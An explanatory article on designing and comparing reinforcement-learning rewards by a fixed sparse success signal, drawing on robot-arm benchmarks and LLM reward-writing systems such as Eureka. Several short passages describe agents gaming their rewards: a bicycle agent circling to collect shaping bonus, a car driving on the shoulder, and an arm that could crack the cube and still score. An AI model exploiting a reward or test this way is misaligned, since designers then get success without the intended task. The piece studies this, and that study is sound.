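# Comparing Reward Functions by a Fixed Sparse Task-Completion Reward

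## Background: why the training reward and the measure of success are kept apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The agent is typically a program that controls a robot or plays a game, and the reward is a numerical signal that a designer writes. Designers with the same task in mind often write quite different rewards, and agents trained on them behave differently. A common way to tell which reward is better is to train an agent on each one and count how often each agent completes the task. The count uses a separate signal, the same for every agent, which is typically 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

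This method assumes that the reward function an agent learns from can differ from the function its designer uses to judge it. Standard practice uses the same function for both. The argument for separating them is based on a few definitions and some small experiments.

### A robot arm and a cube

A robot arm at a table might have to pick up a cube, raise it to a target height and hold it there for two seconds. The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as a tuple $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{U}, p, R, \gamma)$.

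$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states. A state has to contain everything about the present that affects the future: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the cube and, for this task, a timer for how long the cube has been at the target height. Without the timer, the agent could not distinguish a cube that has just arrived from one that has been there for 1.9 seconds and is about to count as a success. $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of actions, here the commands to the motors. At twenty commands a second, the default in the robot simulator robosuite, the two-second hold lasts forty steps. The function $p$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each step.

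The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return of an episode is the discounted sum

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 200, ten seconds into the episode, adds only about 0.14 to the return, so the agent earns a higher return by getting the reward sooner. A policy $\pi(u \mid x)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return.

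The simplest reward for the cube task is a sparse one, which is 1 on the step when the two seconds are up and 0 on every other step. *DrS* (2024), which presents a method for learning rewards from data, points out that such a reward is easy to define for pick-and-place tasks but makes exploration hard. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it will almost never grasp the cube, lift it and keep it still for forty steps. Until it does, every episode returns zero, and the learner gets no information about which motions are better.

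A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. The robosuite documentation describes both a sparse and a dense reward for a simpler task, in which the arm only has to lift the cube. The sparse version gives 2.25 when the cube is lifted and nothing before. The dense version gives up to 1 for bringing the gripper near the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, SAPIEN, uses a reaching term of $1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. This is 0.24 at ten centimetres and 0.90 at one centimetre, so the reward rises with each small move towards the cube. The tutorial's lifting term adds one point for every two centimetres that the cube rises, with no upper limit. That would suit the holding task poorly, because an arm that raised the cube as far as it could reach would receive more reward than one that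 stopped at the target height.

Adding reward terms that guide learning towards the task is known as shaping, and it can lead an agent to earn reward without completing the task. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes a simulated bicycle-riding agent whose reward included a bonus for travelling towards the goal but no penalty for travelling away from it, so the agent rode in circles. After that experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which added terms leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the task.

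### The reward design problem

Suppose the designer of the cube-lifting arm has three candidates, perhaps collected by trial and error: the sparse reward itself, a reward in the style of robosuite and one in the style of SAPIEN. Choosing among them is an optimization problem:

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(\mathcal{A}(R))\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and $R$ is any member of it. The learner $\mathcal{A}$ consists of the training algorithm, its settings and its training budget. It takes a reward and returns a policy. The fitness $F$ is the number the designer assigns to the resulting behaviour. For the cube, $F$ could be the share of episodes in which the arm holds the cube for the full two seconds. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, because the same learner trained on the same reward can produce a different policy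 each time, depending on its random starting values, the actions it explored and where the cube lay. The solution $R^{*}$ is the best candidate in $\mathcal{R}$, but it may still be a poor reward if all the candidates are poor.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) use nearly this form in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes candidate rewards as code. They add the condition that the designer can access $F$ only through queries, each of which runs a policy and returns a score. On their twenty tasks with two robot hands, $F$ is a success-or-failure function.

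The returns that agents collect are not a valid basis for ranking candidate rewards, because each candidate measures return on its own scale. Multiplying every value of a reward by ten raises the return tenfold, but the agent's behaviour may be exactly the same. Ranking the candidates requires a measure that stays fixed across them, such as $F$.

Training on $F$ alone, without $R$, sometimes works, but it gives the learner less guidance. $F$ gives one number for a whole policy, and Ma and colleagues point out that this number contains no information about why a reward worked or failed. $R$ gives a value for each step, which the learner can use to decide which actions to repeat. $F$ can also measure things that would be awkward to train on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a communications network controller that trains on a weighted sum of service quality, energy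 use and smoothness. The book tells researchers to report delay, lost packets, battery failures and broken constraints separately, and calls it a common mistake to treat the reward as the only measure of the result.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

The idea of scoring reward functions by a separate fitness function came from the question of why animals find food, water and play rewarding in themselves when evolution selects for producing offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this as a search for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness across a range of environments.

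The Hungry-Thirsty world is a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms with gaps between them. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These locations stay fixed within a simulated life but change from one life to the next. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent can't eat while thirsty. Fitness increases by one for each step without hunger, and drinking doesn't directly add to it.

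Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidate rewards. Each depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations. The agent learned with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. Fitness accumulated over the whole life, including early mistakes, so a reward that sped up learning had an advantage it would not have had in *Eureka*, where only the final policy counts.

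The best reward in the search had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one, which depended only on hunger, penalized thirst in this way. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and was good only in a narrow range around it, because agents with a much stronger incentive to avoid thirst kept drinking and ate too seldom. The bottom row oddly gives more reward for being thirsty, but the agent is so rarely free of hunger that Singh and colleagues left those states out when they calculated the penalty.

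The simplest reward based on the fitness gave a positive value for each step without hunger and zero for every other step, and it did very badly. Making the reward for hungry steps slightly negative repairs much of the damage. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order, since one is just the other rescaled and shifted by a constant, so a perfect optimizer would treat them alike. Q-learning treats them differently because its value estimates start near zero. When hungry steps have a negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has already tried fall below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them. When hungry steps have zero reward, the agent has no such incentive to explore until it happens to find food.

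Sorg calculates that adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.01 per step acts like starting every entry in the value table 1 point too high. Singh and colleagues presumed this explanation and did not test it separately. However, they chose the best learning rate and exploration rate for each reward from a coarse grid, so poor tuning is an unlikely cause.

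A second experiment, Boxes, used the same grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food, but the agent can eat it only in the step after opening the box, while the lid is half open. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so the agent could not raise its fitness in the first half. Of some 54,000 candidates, the best reward for this version penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open than in any other situation. An agent with this reward spent the first half learning to find and open boxes, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, adds that these agents mostly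 stayed at one box and waited for it to close, while agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two.

These experiments use one simple learner in toy worlds small enough for a near-exhaustive search. They show that the best training reward can differ from the fitness, but not how often that happens on a real robot.

### Why a limited learner gains from a different reward

Training an agent on something other than the goal can help, which is surprising because an agent that is bad at maximizing the fitness will presumably be bad at maximizing other things too. Sorg, whose dissertation Singh and Lewis supervised, worked out when it helps. His optimal reward problem has the same form as the reward design problem above, with one function to express the designer's goals and another to guide the agent. If the candidates include the fitness itself, written as a reward, then training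 on the best candidate is guaranteed to do at least as well as training on the fitness.

To see when it does strictly better, compare four agents. Let $V$ be the fitness an agent achieves. "Limited" stands for the best agent the designer can afford to build, with finite memory, computing power and time, and "unlimited" for the best agent possible in principle. Then

$$V(\text{limited, fitness}) \le V(\text{limited, best reward}) \le V(\text{unlimited, fitness}) = V(\text{unlimited, best reward})$$

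The advantage disappears for an agent with no limits because of the equality on the right. Such an agent already behaves as well as possible when its reward is the fitness, so no other reward can improve its behaviour. A cleverly chosen reward therefore helps only by making up for something that the agent cannot do.

Sorg tested this on an agent that looks for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. The agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm is never more than eight steps away. If the agent looks only three steps ahead, it usually sees no reward and wanders. Sorg added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current position, which turned the wandering into a systematic search. The bonus improved performance at intermediate planning depths, in some cases by as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference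 at depths of eight or more, or at a depth of zero, where the agent doesn't plan and so acts at random under any reward.

In a variant of the experiment, the agent could plan without limit, but it could not see the worm until it stood on it and could not remember where it had already looked. Trained on fitness alone, it kept returning to the same empty spot and found about 0.000009 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for acting at random. With the bonus for unfamiliar actions, the same agent reached 0.0745, and an agent that kept proper track of the places it had searched reached 0.115. Fitness as a training reward therefore did far worse than no reward, while a different reward closed more than half of the gap to the agent that kept track of its search.

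The training budget is also a limit. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. An agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favoured fish and penalized worms. Agents trained on the designer's valuation switched to fish only at around 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had added whichever constant to that valuation worked best for each lifetime.

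The cube-lifting arm is limited in the same sense. It has a fixed number of practice episodes and explores partly at random, so a reward for reaching and grasping can raise its success rate even though the designer doesn't care about either. With many more episodes, the benefit could disappear and a different candidate reward could score highest.

### The question the comparison answers

Comparing rewards by task completion therefore shows only which of them makes a given learner, with a given budget, complete a given task most reliably.

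How well a reward expresses what the designer wants is separate from how well it trains agents. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, the simple hunger reward expressed the fitness exactly but trained poor agents. The reward that trained the best agents expressed the fitness badly. It penalized thirst when the agent was hungry and gave extra reward for thirst when the agent was not hungry.

The comparison also takes the fitness as given. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and leaves the problem of discovering them to other research. He illustrates that problem with a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing, and drives on the shoulder because nobody thought to forbid it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the designer's real preferences, $r^{*}$, from the proxy that the agent optimizes instead, $\hat{r}$.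 Some goals may be impossible to express as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward computed from the latest step alone can represent a set of preferences only if they meet five conditions. One condition is that the designer can rank any two outcomes or is truly indifferent between them.

A designer wrote $F$ too, so it can differ from $r^{*}$. For the cube, $F$ depends only on height and time. An arm that grips the cube hard enough to crack it still gets a perfect score if it holds the pieces at the right height for two seconds.

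## Writing the success signal and fixing it in advance

Even on a task as simple as holding up a cube with a robot arm, two researchers can both report a success rate of 80% and mean different things by it. To make the number definite, the designer has to specify the condition for success, how long that condition must last, the time limit, when an episode ends, which starting states to test, and how to average the episodes.

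### What the signal has to specify

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of fifty tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. Yu and colleagues wrote a dense reward for every task but judged agents by a separate test, usually whether an object is within a set distance of its goal. That distance is 2 cm for pressing a button, 5 cm for pushing a puck and 7 cm for picking one up and placing it. A few tasks have a different kind of test, such as whether the nail has travelled more than 9 cm into the wood. The dense reward and the test don't always match. In the pick-and-place task, the reward reaches its maximum only within 5 cm of the goal, so a puck 6 cm away counts as a success but doesn't earn the maximum reward.

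Tasks with the same name can have different success conditions. In *ManiSkill2* (2023), another robotics benchmark, PickCube succeeds when the cube is within 2.5 cm of a goal position and the robot is static. *MOTIF* (2026) describes PickCube as lifting the cube more than 2.5 cm above the surface, so an arm that lifts the cube and keeps moving would pass. The peg-insertion test in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) is adapted from a Meta-World task but doubles errors in two of the three directions. A peg 4 cm off in one of those directions counts as 8 cm off and fails, but it would pass the plain 7 cm test that Yu and colleagues list.

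Benchmarks also differ on how long success must last. The original *ManiSkill* (2021) requires a drawer to be 90% open and then to stay still for a while. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) gives a height tolerance of 5 mm for stacking cubes in the successor, ManiSkill3, and requires the top cube to be stationary and free of the gripper. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows Meta-World's original rule, under which reaching the goal at any point in the episode is enough. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) also uses Meta-World but counts an episode as a success only if the goal condition holds at the final step. A puck that slides through the goal area and out the other side therefore succeeds only under the original rule.

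The time limit can matter just as much. Yu and colleagues let an episode run for 500 steps, while *MemCorr-DP* (2026) allows 200 on Meta-World's door tasks. A policy that always needs 300 steps would score 100% under the longer limit and zero under the shorter one. *MemCorr-DP* also stops each episode at the first success, which saves computing time but prevents checking whether the door would have stayed in place.

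A success rate is also an average over starting states. Meta-World varies the positions of objects and goals, partly because an agent could otherwise memorize that an object in a particular place is always a door. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks, starts the robot within two metres of the object it has to pick up, facing it and not colliding with anything. A high score from those starting states doesn't show that the robot could cross the house to find the object.

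In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) run 50 test episodes per task, one for each goal position, and repeat the training with ten random seeds. They report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. Yu and colleagues instead averaged each task's maximum success rate, which probably overstates every method's performance somewhat, since the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

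A complete signal might therefore require the cube's centre to stay within 2.5 cm of the target height for forty consecutive steps. The arm would have 400 steps, or twenty seconds, and the episode would end early only on success. The cube would start at a random point in a 20 cm square, and the score would be the share of successes over 100 such starts, averaged over ten training runs.

### Turning success into a number

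Some task scores are not sparse. In Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel, Ma and colleagues score running robots by their forward speed. An average of two metres per second could come from a robot that always runs at that speed, or from one that runs twice as fast but falls at the start of every other episode. A sparse signal needs a threshold. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that has to stand up, where the success function is 1 when the torso is above a certain height and 0 otherwise.

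Once the success condition is fixed, the designer can write the signal in several forms. It can give a reward of 1 on the step that completes the task, −1 on every step before completion, or 1 on every step where the condition holds. Comparing two policies shows how much this choice matters. The steady policy always succeeds at step 100. The fast policy succeeds at step 10 in half of all episodes and never succeeds in the rest. Both keep the object in place after succeeding, and every episode runs to its time limit.

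| Form of the signal | Steady policy | Fast policy | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on success, no discount | 1.00 | 0.50 | Steady |
| 1 on success, discount 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.45 | Fast |
| −1 per step until success, limit 200 | −99 | −104.5 | Steady |
| −1 per step until success, limit 150 | −99 | −79.5 | Fast |
| Count of successful steps, limit 200 | 101 | 95.5 | Steady |
| Count of successful steps, limit 150 | 51 | 70.5 | Fast |

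Without discounting, the expected return from a reward of 1 on success is the success rate, so the steady policy scores twice as high as the fast one. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ reverses the order. If success at step $t$ is worth $\gamma^t$, the steady policy scores $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and the fast one $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.45$. (The return defined in the previous section has one less factor of $\gamma$, which raises both scores by about 1% and doesn't change their order.) The steady policy scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.992. A designer who cares about reliability should therefore use the discount only in training and score the trained policies without it.

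A reward of −1 per step makes the ranking depend on the time limit, because a failed episode loses one point for every step it runs. Here the two policies tie at a limit of 189 steps. This reward can also favor a policy that fails early, if failure ends the episode. For example, if an episode ends when the cube falls off the table, an arm that knocks it off at step 20 loses only about 20 points and beats the steady policy. The usual remedy is to subtract a point for each remaining step of a failed episode as well.

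With discounting and no time limit, an episode that succeeds at step $T$ has a total of

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^{T-1}}{1-\gamma},$$

which depends on $T$ only through $\gamma^{T-1}$. The −1 form then ranks policies exactly as the discounted 1-on-success form does.

If success lasts once reached, the count of successful steps equals the time limit minus the steps before success, so it gives the same order as the −1 form. If the arm keeps dropping the cube and picking it up again, the two forms can give different orders, and only the count reflects how long the cube was in place.

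Researchers sometimes train on one form of the success signal and report another. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent receives 1 whenever Meta-World's success condition is true and 0 otherwise, but the reported result is whether the agent succeeded at any moment. If an episode continues after the first success, the training reward adds up to a discounted count of successful steps. The agent therefore gets a higher return by staying at the goal, although staying does not change the reported result.

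### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Some tasks can't be expressed as an ordinary Markov reward, even when it is easy to check from a recording whether an agent did them. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

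One of their examples has two states and two actions. A robot moves back and forth between a left and a right room, each with a red and a green button, and presses one button per visit. Its task is to press a different colour in each room, and either assignment of colours is acceptable. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One of them presses red in the left room and the other presses green there, so the two buttons must be equally good in that room. By the same argument, they are equally good in the right room. But then pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though it fails the task.

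The obstacle disappears if the state includes the colour of the last button the robot pressed, because the reward can then be 1 for switching colours. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper, notes more generally that an inexpressible task can indicate that the state description is inadequate. The timer in the cube task likewise adds information to the state that the reward needs.

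The theorem assumes a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and deterministic policies, and it does not consider how agents learn. Within those limits, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

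A success signal can avoid this restriction because the designer can compute it from the whole episode after it ends. For example, some success conditions in *ManiSkill-HAB* cap the robot's cumulative collision force since the start of the episode at 10,000 newtons. A program can easily add up the force from a recording, but a Markov reward can penalize breaking the cap only if the state includes the running total.

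### How well people specify goals

A success condition is a goal in the everyday sense. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people who were not AI experts find goals easier to write correctly than rewards. In their main study of writing specifications, fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of scores for taking a given action while a given fact was true. The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each reward and checked whether it matched the video.

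Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include something that was true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. Part of the gap comes from marking the rewards more leniently. A reward still counted as correct if it allowed behaviours besides the one in the video, while an incomplete list of facts counted as wrong. Without those lenient cases, the figure for rewards drops to 38%, still about twice the figure for goals.

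Two follow-ups removed the difference. When the videos showed facts becoming false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. When another fifteen scored only facts, not actions, both figures were 67%. A separate group of fifteen picked which of three videos matched a given specification and were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

Participants in the main study still much preferred goals. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and 87% found goals easier. Ease is therefore a poor guide to correctness here. The samples were small, though, and each task had only six or seven facts and no randomness, so the percentages may not apply to an engineer writing a test for a real robot. Such an engineer could very likely still make the same typical mistake, since it is a confusion about when a condition has to hold.

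### Why the signal comes before the candidates

The designer should fix the success signal before seeing how any candidate reward performs. Most of the choices involved have several defensible answers, which can favour different candidates. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and the designer can pick among three independent tests, each equally likely to favour either candidate. The designer's favourite wins at least one test with probability $1 - (1/2)^3 = 0.875$. Real tests are correlated, so the probability would be lower, but still above one half unless the tests always agreed.

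A designer can do this in good faith. One who sees a promising arm fail because the cube sat 2.6 cm from the target may conclude that 3 cm was the right tolerance all along, but is unlikely to look for near misses in the arms that seemed unpromising.

Later changes also make old and new results incomparable. McLean and colleagues document a case in which the training rewards changed, rather than the success test. Meta-World got a new set of dense rewards without clear documentation, and researchers kept comparing success rates across the two versions. One publication reported success rates on ten tasks of 71.8% for Soft Modularization and 88.7% for a newer method, MOORE. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on the new rewards, Soft Modularization reached 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%. On the old rewards, Soft Modularization scored 71.4%, close to its published figure. MOORE's apparent 17-point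 lead came largely from the change in rewards. An unannounced change to a success test could mislead readers in the same way.

Sometimes a success test is wrong and the designer has to correct it. The fair procedure is to publish the corrected test as a new version and rescore every candidate with it, including those already rejected. Saved recordings make this easy. But if the old test guided the search for candidates, rescoring isn't enough, because the search may have missed rewards that would have scored well on the new test.

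Heng and colleagues point out that different people often write the task description and the success code, and that the two may contradict each other. It is better to look for such contradictions at the start. They have a language model reconcile the description with the code before another model begins writing rewards. In tests on four tasks, this step alone improved the resulting rewards only marginally, but it gives the search and the scoring the same target.

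### Showing the signal or withholding it

The person or language model writing the candidate rewards may or may not be told how the designer will judge them. Heng and colleagues hide the success code from the model that writes the rewards. However, they use success rates to pick the best candidate in each round, and the model builds on that candidate in the next, so information about the test still reaches it indirectly. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, separate reward writing from the success test more fully. Their system chooses among candidates by having a model watch videos of the trained agents and rate how well they carried out each part of the instructions. The benchmark's own success test measures the result separately.

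Withholding the test makes a high success rate more convincing, because nobody could have tailored the rewards to the test's wording or its mistakes. But the comparison then partly measures how well people guess the test's requirements. An engineer told only to "pick up the cube" can't know that the robot must also come to rest, and may score lower than a colleague who happened to assume it.

Showing the engineer the success test removes the guesswork but doesn't make the job trivial. Lee and colleagues trained agents on twelve ManiSkill tasks, using the success test directly as a sparse reward. These agents succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 74% for agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards.

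A reasonable compromise is to publish the success condition but withhold the cases used in the final test. *ManiSkill2* does this for a task of picking up household objects. Researchers receive demonstrations for 74 objects, and the final evaluation adds 40 that the organizers keep confidential.

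## Training an agent on each candidate and scoring it

Suppose the designer trains an arm on the cube task with each candidate reward. The arm trained with candidate A succeeds in 80% of its test episodes, the one trained with B succeeds in 65%, and the one trained with C never succeeds. C is clearly a bad reward for this learner. Whether the designer can conclude that A is better than B depends on how many episodes and training runs the percentages come from, and on how many other candidates the designer tried.

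### Generating candidates and rejecting broken ones

Eureka set the pattern for automating the search. Ma and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained an agent on each. The system then gave GPT-4 the candidate with the highest fitness and a summary of its training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions. Each search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

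The training summary lists the value of each reward term at intervals. For the cube, it might show the reaching term at its maximum while the lifting term stays at zero, which suggests that the arm touches the cube but never lifts it. When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the fitness values alone, the average score on their Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

Some generated rewards crash. If each has only a 0.2 probability of running, the chance that all 16 fail is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. Ma and colleagues found at least one working reward in the first batch on every task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark for such systems, describes a typical check before training. The code must define a function of the right form, run for one step within 60 seconds and return finite numbers.

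A reward can pass that check and still be useless. In one batch for Meta-World's button-pressing task, all eight candidates passed, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Stricter checks don't necessarily help. BIRD tried requiring each candidate to give more reward to a scripted expert than to a random policy, and this rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

Recent systems keep Eureka's loop but carry more information from one round to the next. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a revision of an earlier reward. It chooses which branch to extend by adding three quantities: the fitness found along the branch, a bonus for branches it has seldom visited, and the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The last two count for less as the search goes on. If a candidate crashes, the language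 model receives the error message and repairs the code.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, store individual reward terms, which they call modules, and build each candidate as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $m_k$ a module and $w_k$ its weight. The weights combine the language model's judgement with the correlation between each module's value and the agent's performance during training. If every candidate in a round falls too far below the best result so far, the system returns to the previous set of modules.

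In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the five best rewards found so far and give the language model three roles. An "Explorer" writes unusual rewards, a "Guardian" cautiously repairs the best one, and an "Evolver" combines two good ones. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth.

### Training under equal budgets

The candidates need the same training algorithm, settings and number of training steps, because otherwise a difference in success rates could come from the training. Ma and colleagues trained every agent with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy through small changes, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the hand-written rewards. This favoured the hand-written rewards, yet the rewards from their system, Eureka, did better on 83% of the 29 tasks.

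A designer could instead tune the settings separately for each candidate, as Singh and colleagues did in the Hungry-Thirsty world. This measures how good each reward is when the learner's settings suit it best, but it requires many more training runs.

In a comparison of systems that write rewards, the number of candidates is also part of the budget. Chang and colleagues varied this number for R2E on a two-handed task with a pen. With 16 candidates per round, the success rate rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five. With five rounds, it rose from 60% at four candidates per round to 95% at 24. A system that tried 120 candidates could beat one that tried only 20 without having a better method. Chang and colleagues therefore gave all systems 80 candidates in their main comparison.

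Many searches train each candidate only briefly to save computing time. Liu and colleagues trained each candidate for 3,000 epochs, where an epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy, and then trained the best one from scratch for 20,000. Brief training favours rewards that produce results quickly, as short agent lifetimes did in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, so the search could discard the reward that would have scored highest after 20,000 epochs.

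A learner that is too strong can also make the comparison uninformative. For Meta-World, BIRD deliberately uses a modest learner, PPO with standard settings and a million steps per candidate. The stated reason is that a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between candidates.

### Choosing a checkpoint

An agent's success rate can fall as well as rise during training, so the designer has to decide which saved copy of the policy, or checkpoint, to score. Ma and colleagues scored ten checkpoints from each training run, took the highest fitness from each run, and averaged these values over five runs. They used the same number of checkpoints for every method.

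That rule applies equally to every candidate but still favours erratic training. Suppose one candidate's checkpoints alternate between success rates of 30% and 90%, while another's stay at 80%. The first candidate scores 90% and wins, although its average is only 60%. The score makes sense if the designer will save and use the best checkpoint. Even then, part of the 90% may be luck, and testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would give a fairer estimate.

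Scoring the last checkpoint avoids this problem, but the policy may happen to perform unusually badly at that point. A third option is to choose the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate reward. This choice doesn't use the success signal, so the test episodes remain a fresh measurement.

### Counting episodes and training runs

A success rate from a few episodes is a rough estimate. If candidates A and B have true success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ and the designer tests each trained agent on $n$ episodes, the standard error of the difference is

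$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

If A's true success rate is 0.80 and B's is 0.65, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is about 0.20 with ten episodes each, which is larger than the 0.15 gap. B would score higher than A about 15% of the time and tie with it another 15%. With 100 episodes each, the standard error falls to about 0.06, and B would score higher less than 1% of the time. Starting both arms from the same 100 cube positions usually reduces the error further, since neither can draw an easier set.

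These figures describe two particular trained arms. Training again on the same reward with a different random seed can produce a much better or worse arm. The seed is the number that determines the chance events in a run. Liu and colleagues report success rates for three systems on ten two-handed tasks, each from five training runs. In 9 of the 30 cases, the standard deviation between runs is above 0.15, and in one it is 0.465.

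With $k$ training runs per candidate and $n$ test episodes per run, the variance of a candidate's average success rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Extra test episodes shrink only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 0.15 for both A and B, a budget of 100 episodes per candidate gives these standard errors for the difference:

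| Training runs per candidate | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |

With one run per candidate, even an unlimited number of test episodes would leave a standard error of 0.21. Reducing it to 0.06 would take about 13 runs per candidate, with 100 episodes per run. Since C is so far behind, the designer could use most of these runs for A and B.

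### Retesting the winner

Picking the candidate with the highest score also tends to pick the luckiest one. Suppose a designer has eight equally good candidates, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and tests each trained agent on ten episodes. If $X$ is the number of successes for one candidate, the expected number for the best of the eight is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\Big[1 - P(X \le j)^8\Big] \approx 7.2$$

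The best of eight equally good candidates therefore appears to succeed about 72% of the time. With 80 candidates, the figure is 86%. Testing each of the eight on 100 episodes lowers the winner's apparent rate to about 57% if training runs don't vary, but a standard deviation of 0.15 in success rate between runs raises it back to about 72%.

Real candidates often differ much more than this. In the button-pressing batch, scores ranged from 0% to 89%. When candidates differ that much, the winner is probably a good reward, but its score is still likely to be too high.

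The remedy is to train new agents on the winning reward with fresh seeds and report only their results. Ma et al., Gao et al., Liu et al. and Chang et al. all use five new training runs for this. When Liu et al. removed parts of MLREF, the search often picked rewards that had scored well during the search but did worse in the final test. With the full system, the reward that scored best in the search also scored best in the final test on all three tasks they checked.

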